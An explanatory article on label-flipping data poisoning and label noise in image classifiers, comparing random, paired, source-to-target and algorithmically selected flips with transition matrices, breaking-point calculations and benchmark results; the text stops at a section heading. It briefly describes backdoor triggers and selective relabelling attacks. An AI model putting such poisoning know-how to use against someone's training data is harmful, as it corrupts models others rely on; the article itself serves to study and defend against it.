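# Targeted and Random Label Flipping: How the Pattern of Wrong Labels Changes the Harm

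## What label flipping is and how its harm is measured

Label flipping corrupts a machine-learning model's training data by changing the labels of some examples but not the examples themselves. A photograph of a dog, for instance, might be relabeled "cat". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats label flipping as a form of data poisoning in which the attacker is "restricted to changing the training labels". Wrong labels also arise without an attacker. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018), which proposes a way of training on unreliable labels, names crowdsourcing and online queries as everyday sources. The harm from wrong labels depends on how many there are, which ones are wrong, and how the harm is measured.

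### How a classifier learns, and who can change its labels

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most are neural networks, which output a probability for every class and choose the most probable one. During training, a loss function compares those probabilities with the image's label. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the labelled class. For each small batch of images, the training program computes how the loss would change with each of the network's parameters (its internal numbers) and shifts them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After training, the developers measure the network's performance on a test set of correctly labelled images that were not used in training.

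This procedure does not check whether a label is right. Suppose a half-trained network looks at a dog and gives 0.9 to "dog" and 0.05 to "cat". With the correct label the loss is about 0.1; with the label flipped to "cat" it is about 3.0. The wrong label also causes a larger correction. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives the gradient for the standard softmax classifier, in which the push on each class's score is proportional to the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the others) minus the predicted probability. The correct label pushes the dog score up by 0.1 units, while the wrong one pushes it down by 0.9 and pushes the cat score up by 0.95.

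The people who train a model often do not write its labels. As datasets grew, practitioners automated and outsourced their curation, and Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, say this gave attackers their opening. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, list open-source datasets, web scraping and third-party data vendors among the weak points. An annotator who is given the images and a fixed list of labels can corrupt the data only by mislabeling it. Federated learning gives outsiders another way in, because many participants train on their own devices and send only model updates to a central server, which averages the updates and never receives the labels. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, describe an attacker who adds their own devices, takes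 over other people's, or bribes the owners.

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, prefer to study attackers who add new bad examples, because changing existing ones requires breaching the defender's database. This objection to label flipping is fair for a finished dataset on a company's own servers, but it is much weaker when the attacker is an annotator or federated participant, who supplies the labels.

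Attackers can also leave the labels alone and alter the images, which is called clean-label poisoning. In one version that Goldblum and colleagues describe, the attacker alters training pictures of one class, too slightly for a person to notice, until the network's internal representation of them is close to that of a chosen test picture. The trained network then tends to put the test picture in that class. A reviewer who compares the altered pictures with their labels finds nothing wrong. The same check would reveal a flipped label, though perhaps nobody will do it for tens of thousands of pictures.

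### Four patterns of wrong labels

A transition matrix describes a pattern of label flips. Each row is a true class, each column is a label in the training set, and each entry is the probability that an image of the row's class gets the column's label. The examples that follow use three classes of equal size (cat, dog and truck), with 20% of all labels wrong in each example.

Random flipping picks labels at random and moves each to a wrong class picked at random. Papers also call it symmetric or uniform noise.

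| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Truck | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The overall flip rate is the share of all training labels that actually change. It can be lower than the stated rate because some experimenters draw the new label from all classes, including the true one, which leaves some labels unchanged. *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) describes both this convention and the one that excludes the true class. With *c* classes and a stated rate of α, drawing from all classes changes only α(*c* − 1)/*c* of the labels. A stated 50% on ten classes can therefore mean 45%.

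Paired flipping affects many or all classes, and every flipped example from a given class gets the same wrong label. It is also called pair noise or asymmetric noise.

| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Truck | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Han and colleagues present this pattern as a simulation of annotators who confuse only very similar classes, but the simulation can be loose. In *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, the wrong label is that of the "adjacent" class. If that means the next class on the list, then in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs whose list begins with airplane, automobile and bird, automobiles are labeled as birds, a mistake no annotator makes often. The difference in shape between the two matrices still matters. With ten classes, the true label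 stays the most common one up to a 90% rate of random flips but only up to a 50% rate of paired flips. *Self-paced Resistance Learning against Overfitting on Noisy Labels* (2021) places these limits on its noise rates.

Source-to-target flipping changes labels from one class, the source, to another, the target, and leaves everything else unchanged. Here the source is dog and the target is cat.

| True class | Labelled cat | Labelled dog | Labelled truck |
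|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The overall flip rate is still 20%, but all the flips are now among the dogs, which make up a third of the data. The within-class flip rate, the share of one class's labels that change, is 60% for dogs and zero for the other classes, so most of the dogs in the training set are labeled "cat".

Selected flipping works on individual images. An algorithm estimates the effect of each possible flip and makes those with the largest estimated effect, up to the number allowed. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, for example, rank images by how far a wrong label would turn the training step away from the direction that correct labels would give. The kind of matrix described above can't capture this selection, because it records how many labels move between classes but not which images they belong to. If 500 of 5,000 dog photographs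 are relabelled "cat", the row for dogs is (0.1, 0.9, 0) whether the 500 were picked at random or were the ones an algorithm ranked highest. The two training sets are still different, and the networks trained on them may differ a good deal.

To capture selection, the probability has to depend on the image *x* as well as on the classes:

T_ij(x) = Pr(training label is j | true label is i, image is x)

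Every image then has its own matrix. If the algorithm is deterministic, the entries that apply to a given image are all 0 or 1, and the matrices together are equivalent to a list of the flipped images with their new labels. Honest mistakes also depend on the image, since a blurred photo of a dog is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one, so even random flipping simplifies what careless annotators do.

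### The attacker's aim, and the word "targeted"

The attacker's aim is separate from the pattern of flips. An attacker may want the model to do badly on everything, or to fail on one class while still doing well on the rest so that nobody becomes suspicious. The attacker may instead want a particular wrong answer to one test image, or to any image that carries a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner. An attack that uses a trigger is known as a backdoor.

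The pattern of flipped labels does not always match the kind of harm the attacker intends. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models that make predictions from labelled rows of a table, the attack relabels malicious rows as benign and never the reverse, but its stated objective is broad loss of accuracy rather than damage to one class. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), the attacker wants the trained network to give a chosen response to a trigger at test time, and achieves this by changing 1,500 selected labels, 3% of the CIFAR-10 training set, without altering any training image. General damage is probably harder to achieve with labels alone. Vassilev and colleagues caution that simple flipping may need a large percentage of wrong labels to cause it.

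Papers use the word "targeted" in at least four ways, which do not match this distinction. Tolpegin and colleagues call an attack targeted if it produces high errors in particular classes, and untargeted if it produces errors everywhere. *GShield* (2025), which proposes a defence for federated learning, uses "targeted label flipping" for both the source-to-target pattern and the aim of ruining the source class. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for attacks on a small number of test samples, and *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) narrows it to a single test point. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi use it for an attacker who steers training towards a set of parameters chosen in advance, regardless of how those parameters affect any class or image.

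The literature uses "targeted" and "untargeted" inconsistently, and the same attack can be called both. *Partner in Crime* (2024), on attacks against federated learning, classes the label flipping of Tolpegin and colleagues as untargeted poisoning, though they themselves describe it as targeted from the abstract onwards. Below, *targeted flipping* refers only to the pattern of wrong labels and includes paired, source-to-target and selected flipping.

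### Three measures of harm

Overall accuracy is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly. Class recall is the same share within one class, such as the share of dog images that the model labels as dogs. The source-to-target error rate is the share of source-class test images that the model assigns to the target class. If a model labels 700 of 1,000 dog test images as dogs, 200 as cats and 100 as something else, its recall for dogs is 70% and its dog-to-cat error rate is 20%. Security papers often report an "attack success rate" instead, which may be the source-to-target error rate or may count only images that carry a trigger.

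An error rate after poisoning has to be compared with the clean model's rate. Before any poisoning, the CIFAR-10 network of Tolpegin and colleagues mistook 200 of 1,000 test dogs for cats, but only 16 of 1,000 airplanes for birds. A 20% error rate after poisoning would therefore be no change for dogs mistaken for cats, but a large increase from 1.6% for airplanes mistaken for birds.

Overall accuracy can also stay high when a model misclassifies nearly all of one class. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) reports an experiment on audio recordings in which flipping 48 labels from truck to car, 0.5% of the training labels, raised the truck-to-car error rate to 95.7%, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. This is partly because trucks made up only about 3% of the data. If only one class's accuracy falls, overall accuracy cannot fall by more than that class's share of the test set, which is about 3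 points for trucks and 10 points for one of ten equal classes.

The near-total failure in that experiment is surprising and calls for some caution, because by the paper's figures the 48 flips changed only about one truck label in six. The limit on the loss of overall accuracy follows from arithmetic, however, and holds whether or not the effect is typical.

### The benchmarks, and one budget counted two ways

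Most of the measurements come from four public collections of small images. MNIST contains handwritten digits in 10 classes, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale images of clothing, with the same numbers of images and classes. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles in 10 classes, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs in the same format, but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images.

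With these sizes, we can convert between the two flip rates. An attacker who changes 2,500 labels in CIFAR-10 has flipped 5% of the 50,000. If the flips are spread evenly over the ten classes, each class has 250 flipped labels and a within-class rate of 5%. If all 2,500 come from one class of 5,000, the within-class rate is 50%. For any dataset with *c* classes of equal size, flips confined to one class have a within-class rate *c* times the overall rate. In CIFAR-100 the factor is 100, so an attacker can relabel an entire class by flipping 1% of all labels.

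Papers also state their budgets in other units. Tolpegin and colleagues give the percentage of malicious participants, each of whom relabels all their source-class images. Because the images are distributed randomly among participants, 10% malicious participants means about 10% of the source class is relabeled, but only about 1% of all CIFAR-10 labels. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi multiply the share of the data that the attacker can reach by the share of those labels that the attacker may change. An attacker who can reach a fifth of the data and flip a quarter of those labels has a budget of 5% overall. This is equivalent to 2,500 flips in CIFAR-10, except that the attacker chooses again in every training round, so an image can have a wrong label in one round and the right one in the next.

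## Why scattered flips are outvoted and concentrated flips are not

In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) trained networks on copies of MNIST with about a fifth of the labels wrong. When they scattered the wrong labels at random, the network still classified nearly 100% of the test digits correctly. When they gave whole groups of similar digits the same wrong label, overall accuracy fell to about 80%. They explain the difference as a vote among similar training images, in which correct labels usually outnumber scattered wrong ones but are outnumbered where the wrong labels are concentrated.

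### The vote among similar images

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the labelled images, finds the K images most similar to a new one, and outputs the most common label among those K. Drory and colleagues argue that a neural network trained on partly wrong labels also tends to output the most common label among similar training images. Two images count as similar if the network's next-to-last layer turns them into similar lists of numbers, called features, so two photographs of dogs can be neighbours even if few of their pixels match.

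The evidence comes from the probabilities that trained networks output. With a nominal random flip rate of 30% in CIFAR-10, about 73% of the labels around a test image of a dog should be "dog", and each of the other nine classes should have about 3%. The networks' probabilities were close to these shares. With 40% paired flips, most of the probability went to two classes, the true one and its fixed substitute. Wrong labels that never become the most common in a neighbourhood therefore lower the network's confidence without changing its prediction.

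To calculate how often the true label wins, Drory and colleagues start with the probability that a neighbour has label j after the flipping:

q_j = (1 − γ) · C(j) + γ · Σ_k P(j | k) · C(k)

Here γ is the share of training images that the noise process picks, and C(j) is the share of neighbours whose correct label is j. P(j | k) is the probability that a picked image of class k receives label j, and the sum runs over all classes k. The first term covers neighbours that the process did not pick, and the second covers those it relabelled as j.

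Suppose that n_j of the K neighbours have label j, that there are c classes, and that t is the true class. The true label then wins with probability

Q = Σ [K! / (n_1! · n_2! · … · n_c!)] · q_1^(n_1) · q_2^(n_2) · … · q_c^(n_c)

The sum covers every set of label counts for the K neighbours in which n_t is larger than every other count, so a tie counts as a loss. The factorials count the orders in which the same labels could occur, and the powers of q give the probability of each order. The formula treats the neighbours' labels as independent draws, which Drory and colleagues describe as a small approximation.

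### The breaking points

In the simplest case, all the neighbours belong to the true class, and the flipping changes a share ε of their labels. Under random flipping the true label keeps a share of 1 − ε, while each of the c − 1 wrong labels gets ε/(c − 1). The shares become equal when

1 − ε = ε/(c − 1), which gives ε = (c − 1)/c

With ten classes and flips spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the true label remains the most common until the flip rate ε reaches 90%. Under paired flipping, all the flips go to one wrong label, so the true label loses its lead when 1 − ε = ε, at 50%.

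In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) derive the breaking points for cases between paired and random flipping. If the flips from each class are divided equally among s wrong classes, the breaking point is s/(s + 1), which is 50% for one wrong class, 67% for two, 83% for five and 90% for nine. The total number of classes matters only because it limits s. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the breaking point is 99.9% for random flipping but still 50% for paired flipping.

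Their CIFAR-10 experiments fit these limits well. The figures below are overall accuracies, in percent, for a 32-layer network trained with CleanLab, a method that removes images whose labels look wrong. The wrong labels came from the one, two or five classes that looked most like the true one.

| Labels changed | One wrong class (limit 50%) | Two wrong classes (limit 67%) | Five wrong classes (limit 83%) |
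|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.4 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| 40% | 83.4 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| 60% | 21.7 | 73.1 | 81.7 |
| 80% | 4.5 | 8.0 | 50.7 |

Accuracy in each column collapses once the flip rate passes that column's limit. With five wrong classes, accuracy has already fallen far at a flip rate of 80%, just below the limit.

The noise rates stated in Drory and colleagues' experiments need converting before they can be compared with these limits. Their "uniform noise" can redraw the true label, so with ten classes a nominal 90% changes only 81% of labels, and a nominal 100% changes only 90%. Their networks lost noticeable accuracy as the nominal rate approached 90%, somewhat before the theoretical limit. This early decline is expected because, at a nominal 90%, the true label has 19% of the votes and each of the nine other labels has 9%, so in a small neighbourhood one of the nine can easily win by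 chance. Paired flips always change the label, so the 50% limit needs no conversion.

### An example with 25 neighbours

Suppose that 40% of all labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong and that a test image has 25 neighbours, all of its own true class. Under paired flipping each neighbour has the true label with probability 0.6 and the substitute with probability 0.4. The true label needs at least 13 of the 25 votes:

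Q = Σ (from n = 13 to 25) [25! / (n! · (25 − n)!)] · 0.6^n · 0.4^(25 − n) ≈ 0.85

The network would misclassify about 15% of such images. Under random flipping, the true label still has a probability of 0.6, but each of the nine wrong labels has a probability of only 0.4/9, or about 0.044. An average neighbourhood then has 15 true labels and about one of each wrong label. The true label is outvoted in fewer than one neighbourhood in a thousand.

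The size of the neighbourhood strongly affects these results. The table gives the probability that the true label wins when 40% of labels are changed.

| Neighbours | Paired flipping | Random flipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 84% |
| 25 | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 101 | 98% | over 99.9% |

With a single neighbour, the test image takes that neighbour's label, so the pattern of flips makes no difference to overall accuracy. Adding neighbours helps whichever label is already ahead. If paired flipping changes 60% of labels, the true label wins only 15% of the time with 25 neighbours and 2% with 101. With random flipping at the same rate, it still wins about 97% of the time with 25 neighbours.

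Real neighbourhoods often mix classes, which is why the formula includes C. Suppose that 80% of the images around a dog photograph are dogs and 20% are cats, and that 40% of the dog labels change to "cat" and 40% of the cat labels change to "deer". The label "dog" keeps 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the votes. The label "cat" gets 0.32 from the flipped dogs and 0.12 from the unflipped cats, or 0.44. The true label then leads by only 0.04, compared with 0.20 in a neighbourhood of only dogs. If the dog labels had changed to "truck" instead, the second most common label would have only 0.32. By this reasoning, flips towards a similar class should hurt overall accuracy more than flips towards an unrelated one, at least where the classes overlap.

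### Why two-class experiments cannot settle the question

With two classes, each example has only one possible wrong label, so flipping to a random wrong class and flipping to a fixed wrong class are the same operation, with the same transition matrix and the same breaking point of 50%. With more classes, random flipping does less harm because it splits the wrong votes among several classes. A study of a two-class problem such as spam filtering therefore can't measure this difference.

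In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) tested random flip rates of 30% and 60% on datasets with many classes. They halved both rates for a two-class set of film reviews, because 60% wrong labels would have put the true label in the minority.

Two-class experiments can still compare flips in one direction with flips in both. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), a statistical paper on two-class noise, requires the flip rates of the two classes to add up to less than 1, so that a label still carries information about the true class. This is a weaker requirement than having most examples in each class keep their correct label. If 60% of dogs are mislabeled "cat" and 10% of cats are mislabeled "dog", the rates add up to 0.7, and the label "dog" is still good evidence of a dog.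 But a plain vote gets dogs wrong, because most of them are labeled "cat".

### Flips concentrated among similar images

The calculations so far assume that flips fall evenly within each class. Drory and colleagues give the example of an annotator who labels every poodle "cat". Poodles look more like each other than like other dogs, so the neighbours of a test poodle are mostly poodles, and nearly all of them have the wrong label. Most dogs in the dataset are correctly labelled, but few of them are close enough to the test poodle to vote.

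If almost every neighbourhood lies either wholly inside a corrupted region or wholly outside it, the network misclassifies test images from inside these regions and classifies the rest correctly. When test images are distributed like training images, a share γ of them falls inside, so overall accuracy is about 1 − γ. Accuracy therefore falls by about one percentage point for each percentage point of labels flipped.

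Drory and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They first trained a network on clean labels and used its next-to-last layer to turn each training image into a list of 256 numbers. A clustering algorithm then divided the images in each class into k groups. They picked one group per class and gave all its images the same wrong label, fixed in advance for that class. This flipped roughly 10% of the labels when there were ten groups per class and roughly 50% when there were two. Accuracy on both datasets followed the predicted line, with no sign of the resistance that the networks had shown to scattered flips.

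This experiment has an ordinary paired-flipping transition matrix. If the flips had been scattered within each class at the same 20% rate, the true label would have won more than 99.9% of votes among 25 neighbours with the same true class. The loss of about 20 points on MNIST therefore comes almost entirely from where the flips are, which the matrix does not record.

At high flip rates, however, scattered paired flips can reduce overall accuracy more than concentrated flips. Concentrated flips do damage from the start, so they work better for an attacker who can flip only a few labels. Scattered paired flips do little until the rate nears 50%, then cause most test images to be misclassified. At an overall flip rate of 60%, concentrated flips would leave about 40% of test images correctly classified, compared with only 15% for scattered paired flips in the example with 25 neighbours. The comparison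 above 50% is a calculation, since the clustering experiments stopped at about that rate.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general theory in which the flip probabilities can depend on the image. For each rival label, it divides the top label's lead after flipping by the top label's lead before flipping. The smallest of these ratios is the relative signal strength at that image. In the 40% example, it is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 for paired flipping and 0.6 − 0.044 ≈ 0.56 for random flipping. The relative signal strength is zero where the flips have put a wrong label on top.

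They then prove limits on how well any method can learn from the noisy labels alone. Where the signal strength is positive, the worst-case excess error is proportional to 1/√n for n training images and inversely proportional to the signal strength. By that bound, paired flipping at 40% needs nearly eight times as many images as random flipping to reach the same error, because (0.56/0.20)² is about 7.7. Where the signal strength is zero, more images don't help. If such regions hold 20% of a ten-class dataset, the worst-case excess error is at least 18%, the same as from guessing at random in those regions. These bounds don't predict how a particular network will perform, but they support the same conclusion as the vote, that a larger dataset can overcome scattered flips but not a region where the wrong label outnumbers the right one.

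#### Tests of the shape of the noise

Oyen and colleagues tested the effect of location more directly, using artificial data with known class probabilities. They trained small networks on points in a plane, with 100 training points per class and up to ten classes. Accuracy fell most when they took the points that most clearly belonged to their own class, far from any boundary, and flipped them to the most likely wrong class. Changing even 10% or 20% of labels this way reduced accuracy substantially. When they instead flipped every point with equal probability but chose the wrong label to suit each point, accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that under ordinary class-dependent noise. In these tests, which points were flipped mattered more than which wrong label they received.

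The evidence from their photographs is much weaker. On CIFAR-10, they made flips depend on how close an image was to the centres of other classes, measuring closeness with a hash, a short code that is similar for pictures that look alike. On average across the four training methods and three spreads they report, these flips lowered overall accuracy by only about a quarter of a point more than class-dependent flips did at a rate of 20%, and by about one point more at 40%. At the 20% rate, Drory and colleagues' clustered flips lowered accuracy on MNIST by around 20 points.

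The likely reason is that the two experiments concentrated their flips in different senses. Drory and colleagues relabelled entire clusters, which they defined by a trained network's features. A hash that compares visual appearance may group images quite differently from a network that has learned to tell cats from dogs, so flips concentrated by the hash may still be fairly scattered for the network. All four methods were also designed to cope with wrong labels. In the artificial data, the gap between image-dependent and class-dependent noise also seemed to narrow as the number of classes grew. Flips that depend on the image are therefore harmful only if they also outnumber the correct labels among images that the network treats as similar.

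### Random wrong labels partly cancel during training

The vote describes a trained network's predictions, but not how training produces them. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the gradients from random wrong labels roughly cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels add up.

The softmax gradient described earlier, label minus predicted probability, shows why the pattern of flips matters. Suppose 40% of the labels in a group of similar dog images are wrong, and the network, early in training, gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1.

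| Average push on the score of | Paired flipping (dog to cat) | Random flipping |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Cat | +0.30 | −0.06 |
| Each other class | −0.10 | −0.06 |

The correct labels push the network equally hard in both cases. Random wrong labels push it towards nine different classes, and on average none of these gains on the others, while paired wrong labels all push it towards "cat". If the network keeps giving all these images the same output, training stops changing that output when the average push is zero, which happens when the predicted probabilities equal the shares of the labels. The same shares decide the vote, so the two explanations lead to the same result for cross-entropy training.

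Rolnick and colleagues tested whether random label errors cancel out within a batch by varying the batch size from 32 to 256 images on MNIST. Larger batches made the network more robust, as expected if errors cancel better over more labels. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their exact average effect on the loss, accuracy did not fall as the noise increased. Random labels had weakened the useful part of the gradient without changing its direction, and the damage in ordinary training came from batches too small for the errors to average out.

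With 100 randomly labelled examples added for each correctly labelled one, a network still reached 91% accuracy on MNIST, and with ten added it reached 85% on CIFAR-10. Some of the random labels were right by chance, so about 89% of the MNIST labels and 82% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, both below the 90% limit for ten classes. Training close to that limit takes a lot of data. On MNIST, reaching 90% accuracy required about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

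For structured noise, they added 20 noisy labels per clean label on MNIST and gradually favoured one wrong class until it was as common as the correct class. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two were almost equally common, as expected if only the most common label decides the vote. Which class was favoured made little difference, though noise biased towards randomly chosen classes hurt slightly more than noise biased towards easily confused ones. This conflicts with the earlier calculation for mixed neighbourhoods, but MNIST is a poor test of that calculation because its classes hardly overlap.

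These experiments added noisy examples and kept all the clean ones, whereas label flipping removes a correct label every time it adds a wrong one. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more harm than gaining wrong ones, so their results probably understate the harm of flipping labels in a dataset of fixed size. They also limited their claims to noise that no adversary has chosen.

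### Loss functions that tolerate wrong labels

Ghosh and colleagues reach the same breaking points by asking when training on wrong labels has the same best solution as training on correct ones. They call a loss function symmetric if, for any prediction, the losses for all c possible labels add up to a constant, A. Mean absolute error is symmetric. If the network gives the labelled class a probability u, the loss is 2 − 2u, which adds up to 2c − 2 over all the labels. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because the loss for a label grows without limit as its predicted probability approaches zero.

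Under random flipping at a rate ε, the expected loss on an image is the loss for its true label times 1 − ε, plus the losses for the wrong labels times ε/(c − 1). With a symmetric loss the wrong labels' losses add up to A minus the true label's loss, so

expected loss = εA/(c − 1) + [1 − εc/(c − 1)] · (loss for the true label)

The first term is the same for every classifier, and the bracket is positive as long as ε is below (c − 1)/c. Below that rate, the classifier with the lowest loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest loss on the correct ones. The bracket also equals the true label's lead over each rival, which is 0.56 in the 40% example.

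For flips that depend on the class, the proof by Ghosh and colleagues requires the true label to remain more likely than each wrong label in every class. Paired flipping meets this condition when the flip rate is below 50%. Source-to-target flipping fails it once most of the source class has the target label, even if the overall flip rate is low. The proof also requires a bounded loss and a classifier with zero loss on clean data. The second requirement is restrictive, as they acknowledge, because few real problems allow a perfect classifier.

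The choice of loss made a large difference in the experiments. The class-dependent flips came from randomly generated matrices that met the condition. The figures are overall accuracies in percent.

| Dataset and loss | No flips | 60% random flips | Class-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 99.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| MNIST, mean absolute error | 99.2 | 98.0 | 97.1 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 78.1 | 30.8 | 49.0 |
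| CIFAR-10, mean absolute error | 78.1 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

On MNIST, training with mean absolute error is about as accurate as a vote among 25 neighbours, which reaches 97% accuracy at a 60% rate of random flips. On CIFAR-10 it still loses a lot of accuracy, perhaps because no classifier comes near zero loss there. Its gradient can also become very small during training, which slows learning.

More recent work has extended the method but kept the limit for random flips. *rSDNet* (2026) bounds the excess loss for random flip rates below 1 − 1/c, using a loss that is not exactly symmetric. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general way to make other losses symmetric. The guarantee is still for uniform noise and extends to only some kinds of non-uniform noise.

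### Where the nearest-neighbour account fails

The cross-entropy result on MNIST is hard to reconcile with a vote. With 60% random flips, the true label has 40% of the votes and each other label has less than 7%, yet the network classified only 58.9% of test images correctly. It probably memorised the data, fitting individual wrong labels late in training. Drory and colleagues used a held-out tenth of the data to stop training early because memorisation could weaken a network's resistance to wrong labels. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (2019) supports this choice by proving that, under its assumptions, a network stopped early fits the correct labels but mostly not the wrong ones.

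In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) studied networks trained until they fitted every label. When they relabelled 30% of the dogs in CIFAR-10 as cats, such a network labelled roughly 30% of test dogs as cats and left the other classes largely unaffected. A majority vote among 25 neighbours that were all truly dogs would have produced an error rate below 2%. The network behaved more like a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, for which Nakkiran and Bansal prove their conjecture.

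In another experiment the only labels were "animal" and "object", and 30% of cats were wrongly labelled "object". The network misclassified about 30% of test cats but few other animals, even though the labels did not distinguish cats from other animals. So a fully trained network still groups similar images, but the correct labels in a group no longer outvote the wrong ones. In such a network, random and paired flips at the same rate should reduce overall accuracy by about the same amount, and the pattern mainly determines which wrong answers the network gives.

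It is less clear how far this applies to the largest networks. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that large, deep image classifiers do not visibly benefit from early stopping even when many labels are wrong, and perform best on test data after they have fitted the training labels. This contradicts the theory for shallow networks, in which fitting wrong labels eventually makes predictions worse. But the paper compares two points in the same training run, and wrong labels could affect both equally, so the result does not establish that correct labels outvote wrong ones in the fully trained network.

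Even with early stopping, the account does not specify the size of the neighbourhood, K. Drory and colleagues drew a family of curves for different values of K, and the measured accuracies generally followed the family, with some deviations. When they compared a network's output probabilities with the labels of nearby images, they chose the best-fitting K for each test image from a range of 10 to 300. Choosing K separately for each image makes a good fit easier to obtain. The breaking points are stronger evidence because they do not depend on K.

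The clustering experiment measured similarity with a network trained on clean labels, but a network trained on flipped labels learns its own features, so the flips may change which images it treats as similar. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) analyses how features develop in a two-layer network trained with random label noise, and finds two stages of learning. It leaves structured and adversarial flips, and deeper networks, to future work.

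## Accuracy losses on image benchmarks when every class is affected

Paired flipping should reduce overall accuracy much more than random flipping at the same rate if correct labels on similar training images outweigh the wrong ones, but by about the same amount if the network fits every label. Both outcomes appear in measurements on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, depending largely on when in training the experimenters measured accuracy and how many labels they actually changed.

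### Co-teaching's comparison of 2018

Besides testing their own method, Han and colleagues trained an ordinary nine-layer network on data with 45% paired flips, 50% random flips or 20% random flips. They trained it for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), repeated each experiment five times and reported the average accuracy over the last ten epochs. Later papers still build on this comparison. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Contrastive Co-Transformer* (2025), for instance, uses the same settings and reprints many of the 2018 figures next to its own.

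With ordinary training, paired flips reduced accuracy more than random flips only on MNIST, although Han and colleagues describe the paired setting as much harder. Final accuracy on MNIST was 56.5% with paired flips and 66.1% with random flips. On CIFAR-10 the two were nearly equal, at 49.5% and 48.9%. On CIFAR-100 the order reversed, with 32.0% for paired flips and 25.2% for random flips. The random setting had slightly more wrong labels, but this explains only part of the reversal. If accuracy fell in proportion to the number of correct labels, the extra wrong labels would account for about three points of the seven-point gap.

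### Equal nominal rates can hide unequal noise

With ten classes, paired flips at 45% are also close to the 50% limit at which the correct label stops being the most common, while random flips at 50% are far from their limit of 90%. The correct label leads the next most common one by 10 percentage points with paired flips and by 44 with random flips. If a test image's 25 neighbours all belonged to its class, a vote among their labels would be correct about 69% of the time with paired flips and over 99% with random flips. An accuracy gap between these two settings therefore reflects the choice of rates as well as the pattern.

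The setting that most papers call "asymmetric" noise causes more confusion, because on CIFAR-10 it leaves half the classes unchanged. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) introduced it to imitate real mistakes between similar classes. It relabels some trucks as automobiles, some birds as airplanes, some deer as horses, some cats as dogs and some dogs as cats. Airplanes, automobiles, frogs, horses and ships keep their correct labels. The stated noise rate is the fraction of labels flipped within each of the five affected classes.

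*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) gives the formula for converting such a matrix into an overall flip rate:

ε = 1 − Σ_i Pr(true class is i) · T_ii

Each CIFAR-10 class holds a tenth of the images. At a nominal 40%, the five affected classes each keep 60% of their labels and the other five keep all of them, so

ε = 1 − (5 × 0.1 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1 × 1) = 0.20

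The MNIST version also affects five classes (2 becomes 7, 3 becomes 8, 7 becomes 1, and 5 and 6 swap). The CIFAR-100 version affects every class. It divides the 100 classes into 20 groups of five related ones, such as aquatic mammals, and moves labels to the next class in the group. "Asymmetric 40%" therefore means about 20% wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) uses all three recipes unchanged, and *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports actual rates of 20.1% on CIFAR-10 and 39.9% on CIFAR-100.

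At a 40% noise rate on CIFAR-10, random noise flips 20,000 labels, while asymmetric noise flips 10,000. If the classes that asymmetric noise leaves untouched keep their accuracy, overall accuracy cannot fall by more than 50 points.

### The measured losses

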